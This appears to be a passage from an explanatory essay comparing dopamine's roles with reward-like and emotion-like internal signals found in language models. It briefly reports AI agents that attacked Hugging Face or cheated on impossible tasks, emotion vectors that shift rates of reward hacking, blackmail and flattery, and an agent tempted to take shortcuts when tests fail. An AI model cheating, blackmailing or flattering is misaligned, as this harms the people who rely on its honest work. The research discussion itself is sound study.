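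Reward training doesn't seem to have created the value neurons. The researchers compared a Qwen base model with two versions that other teams had trained with verifiable rewards. They picked the top 1 per cent of positions in each model, then divided the number of positions that two models shared by the number that appeared in either. This overlap was about 0.28 between the base model and each trained version, compared with 0.005 by chance. A base model could have learned to estimate success from training text that included worked solutions, failed attempts and corrections, because forecasting how an attempt will end helps to predict the next line.

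A closer test would repeat the rat experiment on a model. Researchers could raise or lower the activity of its dopamine neurons while it works on a hard problem, and measure how long it continues before it gives up or submits a guess. If a higher signal made the model persist without improving its reasoning, the signal would be serving something like dopamine's second role. Xu and colleagues name such targeted changes as a natural next step.

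They also hypothesize that these signals might help explain why models behave differently in tests. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been given impossible tasks. A probe might have shown whether an internal estimate of success fell in those agents before they turned to cheating, or whether they gave up on honest methods for some other reason.

### Learning within a conversation

Even with fixed parameters, a model can learn from what it reads. Suppose a prompt lists 20 choices between two slot machines, with the winnings after each, and the left machine has paid out far more often. A capable model that continues the list will usually pick the left machine. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it lasts only while the text is in the model's input.

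Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama 3 70B learns from rewards in its prompt. They gave it simple reinforcement learning problems as text and analyzed it with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features closely matched the errors in temporal difference learning. Altering these features changed the model's estimates of how good each action was.

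This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the model uses the signal in its calculation. The model learned to do this by predicting text, so a network can develop something like a prediction error without reward training. It is easier to continue a record of someone's choices and winnings if you can work out what that person should expect.

Neuroscientists had already proposed that brains can learn without changing their connections. In 2018 Jane Wang, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind used a reward signal modelled on dopamine to train an artificial network on many related problems, such as choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. At each step, the network received its last action and the resulting reward as input. The team then froze the network's connections and gave it new problems. It still tried the options and settled on the better one, because its ongoing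 activity kept a record of which choices had been rewarded.

Wang and colleagues suggested that the prefrontal cortex works the same way. Dopamine slowly trains its connections over many tasks, and the trained circuit can then learn a new task quickly through its activity alone. On this account, a released language model resembles a brain whose slow learning has stopped but whose fast learning still works. The main difference is that the slow learning came from reward in Wang's network and mostly from text prediction in Llama.

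The signal in Llama is closer to dopamine's first role than to its second, since it helps the model learn which action is rewarded. This doesn't show that the model wants the reward. A base model continuing a gambler's record could predict his disappointment over a lost bet just as it would predict a miser's reaction to a request for money. To test this, researchers could write prompts in which the person choosing prefers to lose, perhaps to let a child win. If the error signal followed that person's aims, it would be part of how the model represents the character. If it kept following the points, it would look more like a general preference for reward.

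### Emotion concepts that change behaviour

The strongest evidence that internal activity can change a model's preferences comes from research on emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, such as calm or desperation. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. Researchers can use the resulting pattern, which the paper calls an emotion vector, to measure how active the emotion concept is, or add it to the model's activity to strengthen the concept.

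The team then asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings that chess players use. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting tables scored 1,374 and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities the model preferred tended to activate the "blissful" vector, and those it avoided the "hostile" one.

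To test for cause and effect, the team added one vector at a time while the model read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. If two activities started with equal scores, raising one by 212 points would lead the model to choose it about 77 per cent of the time, while lowering it by 303 instead would lead the model to choose it about 15 per cent of the time. Across 35 emotions, vectors that were associated with higher preferences in the first experiment also raised preferences in the second. The team reports that the vectors also influence how often the model engages in reward hacking, blackmail and flattery.

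The important resemblance to dopamine's second job is that a temporary change in activity altered the model's choices without changing its parameters. However, the researchers made the change themselves, and it was large, at half the typical size of the model's activity in the affected layers. Choosing between two options on a list is also very different from a rat pressing a lever 300 times, and the experiment tested for emotion rather than effort.

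Like the pull of the salt lever, a vector's activity can depend on context. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking a painkiller and asks for help getting more. When only the dose in the message changes, from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" vector becomes more active in the later layers.

But these signals do not seem to last as hunger does. They reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write. If the model answers a frightened user calmly, the activity shifts from fear to calm as the reply begins. The team found no sign that the assistant has an emotional state of its own that stays active throughout a conversation.

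Researchers have searched for a lasting emotional state in a language model. They wrote dialogues in which a character had a particular feeling but sometimes hid it or talked about something else, and trained a classifier to identify the feeling from the model's activity at every point. The classifier chose among 15 emotions and was right between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content. The team suspects that it had learned quirks of the invented dialogues. A lasting state might still exist in a form that this method can't detect.

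### Needs that come from text

A language model can easily use old knowledge to reverse a preference as soon as circumstances change, as the salt-deprived rats did. Suppose it is writing as a shopkeeper who has always refused to buy salt. If the next paragraph says that the town has run out and the meat is starting to spoil, the shopkeeper will probably buy a sack. This happens without any change to the model's parameters, and the model may never have been trained on this particular story.

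The model has no need that exists apart from the text. The rats' lack of sodium came from their bodies and made the lever attractive without anyone telling them about it. If you remove the paragraph about the shortage, nothing else in the model keeps the shopkeeper interested in salt.

However, text can preserve a state for a long time. A model can look back at earlier words whenever it writes a new one, so, as Sofroniew and colleagues point out, it could keep track of a character's feelings without a constantly active signal. An agent that works on a task for days may also keep notes, for example that half its budget is gone and the tests still fail. Each time it reads them, it could be tempted by the same shortcut again. Whoever controls the notes could end that state by deleting a line, whereas a salt-deprived rat keeps wanting salt until it gets some.
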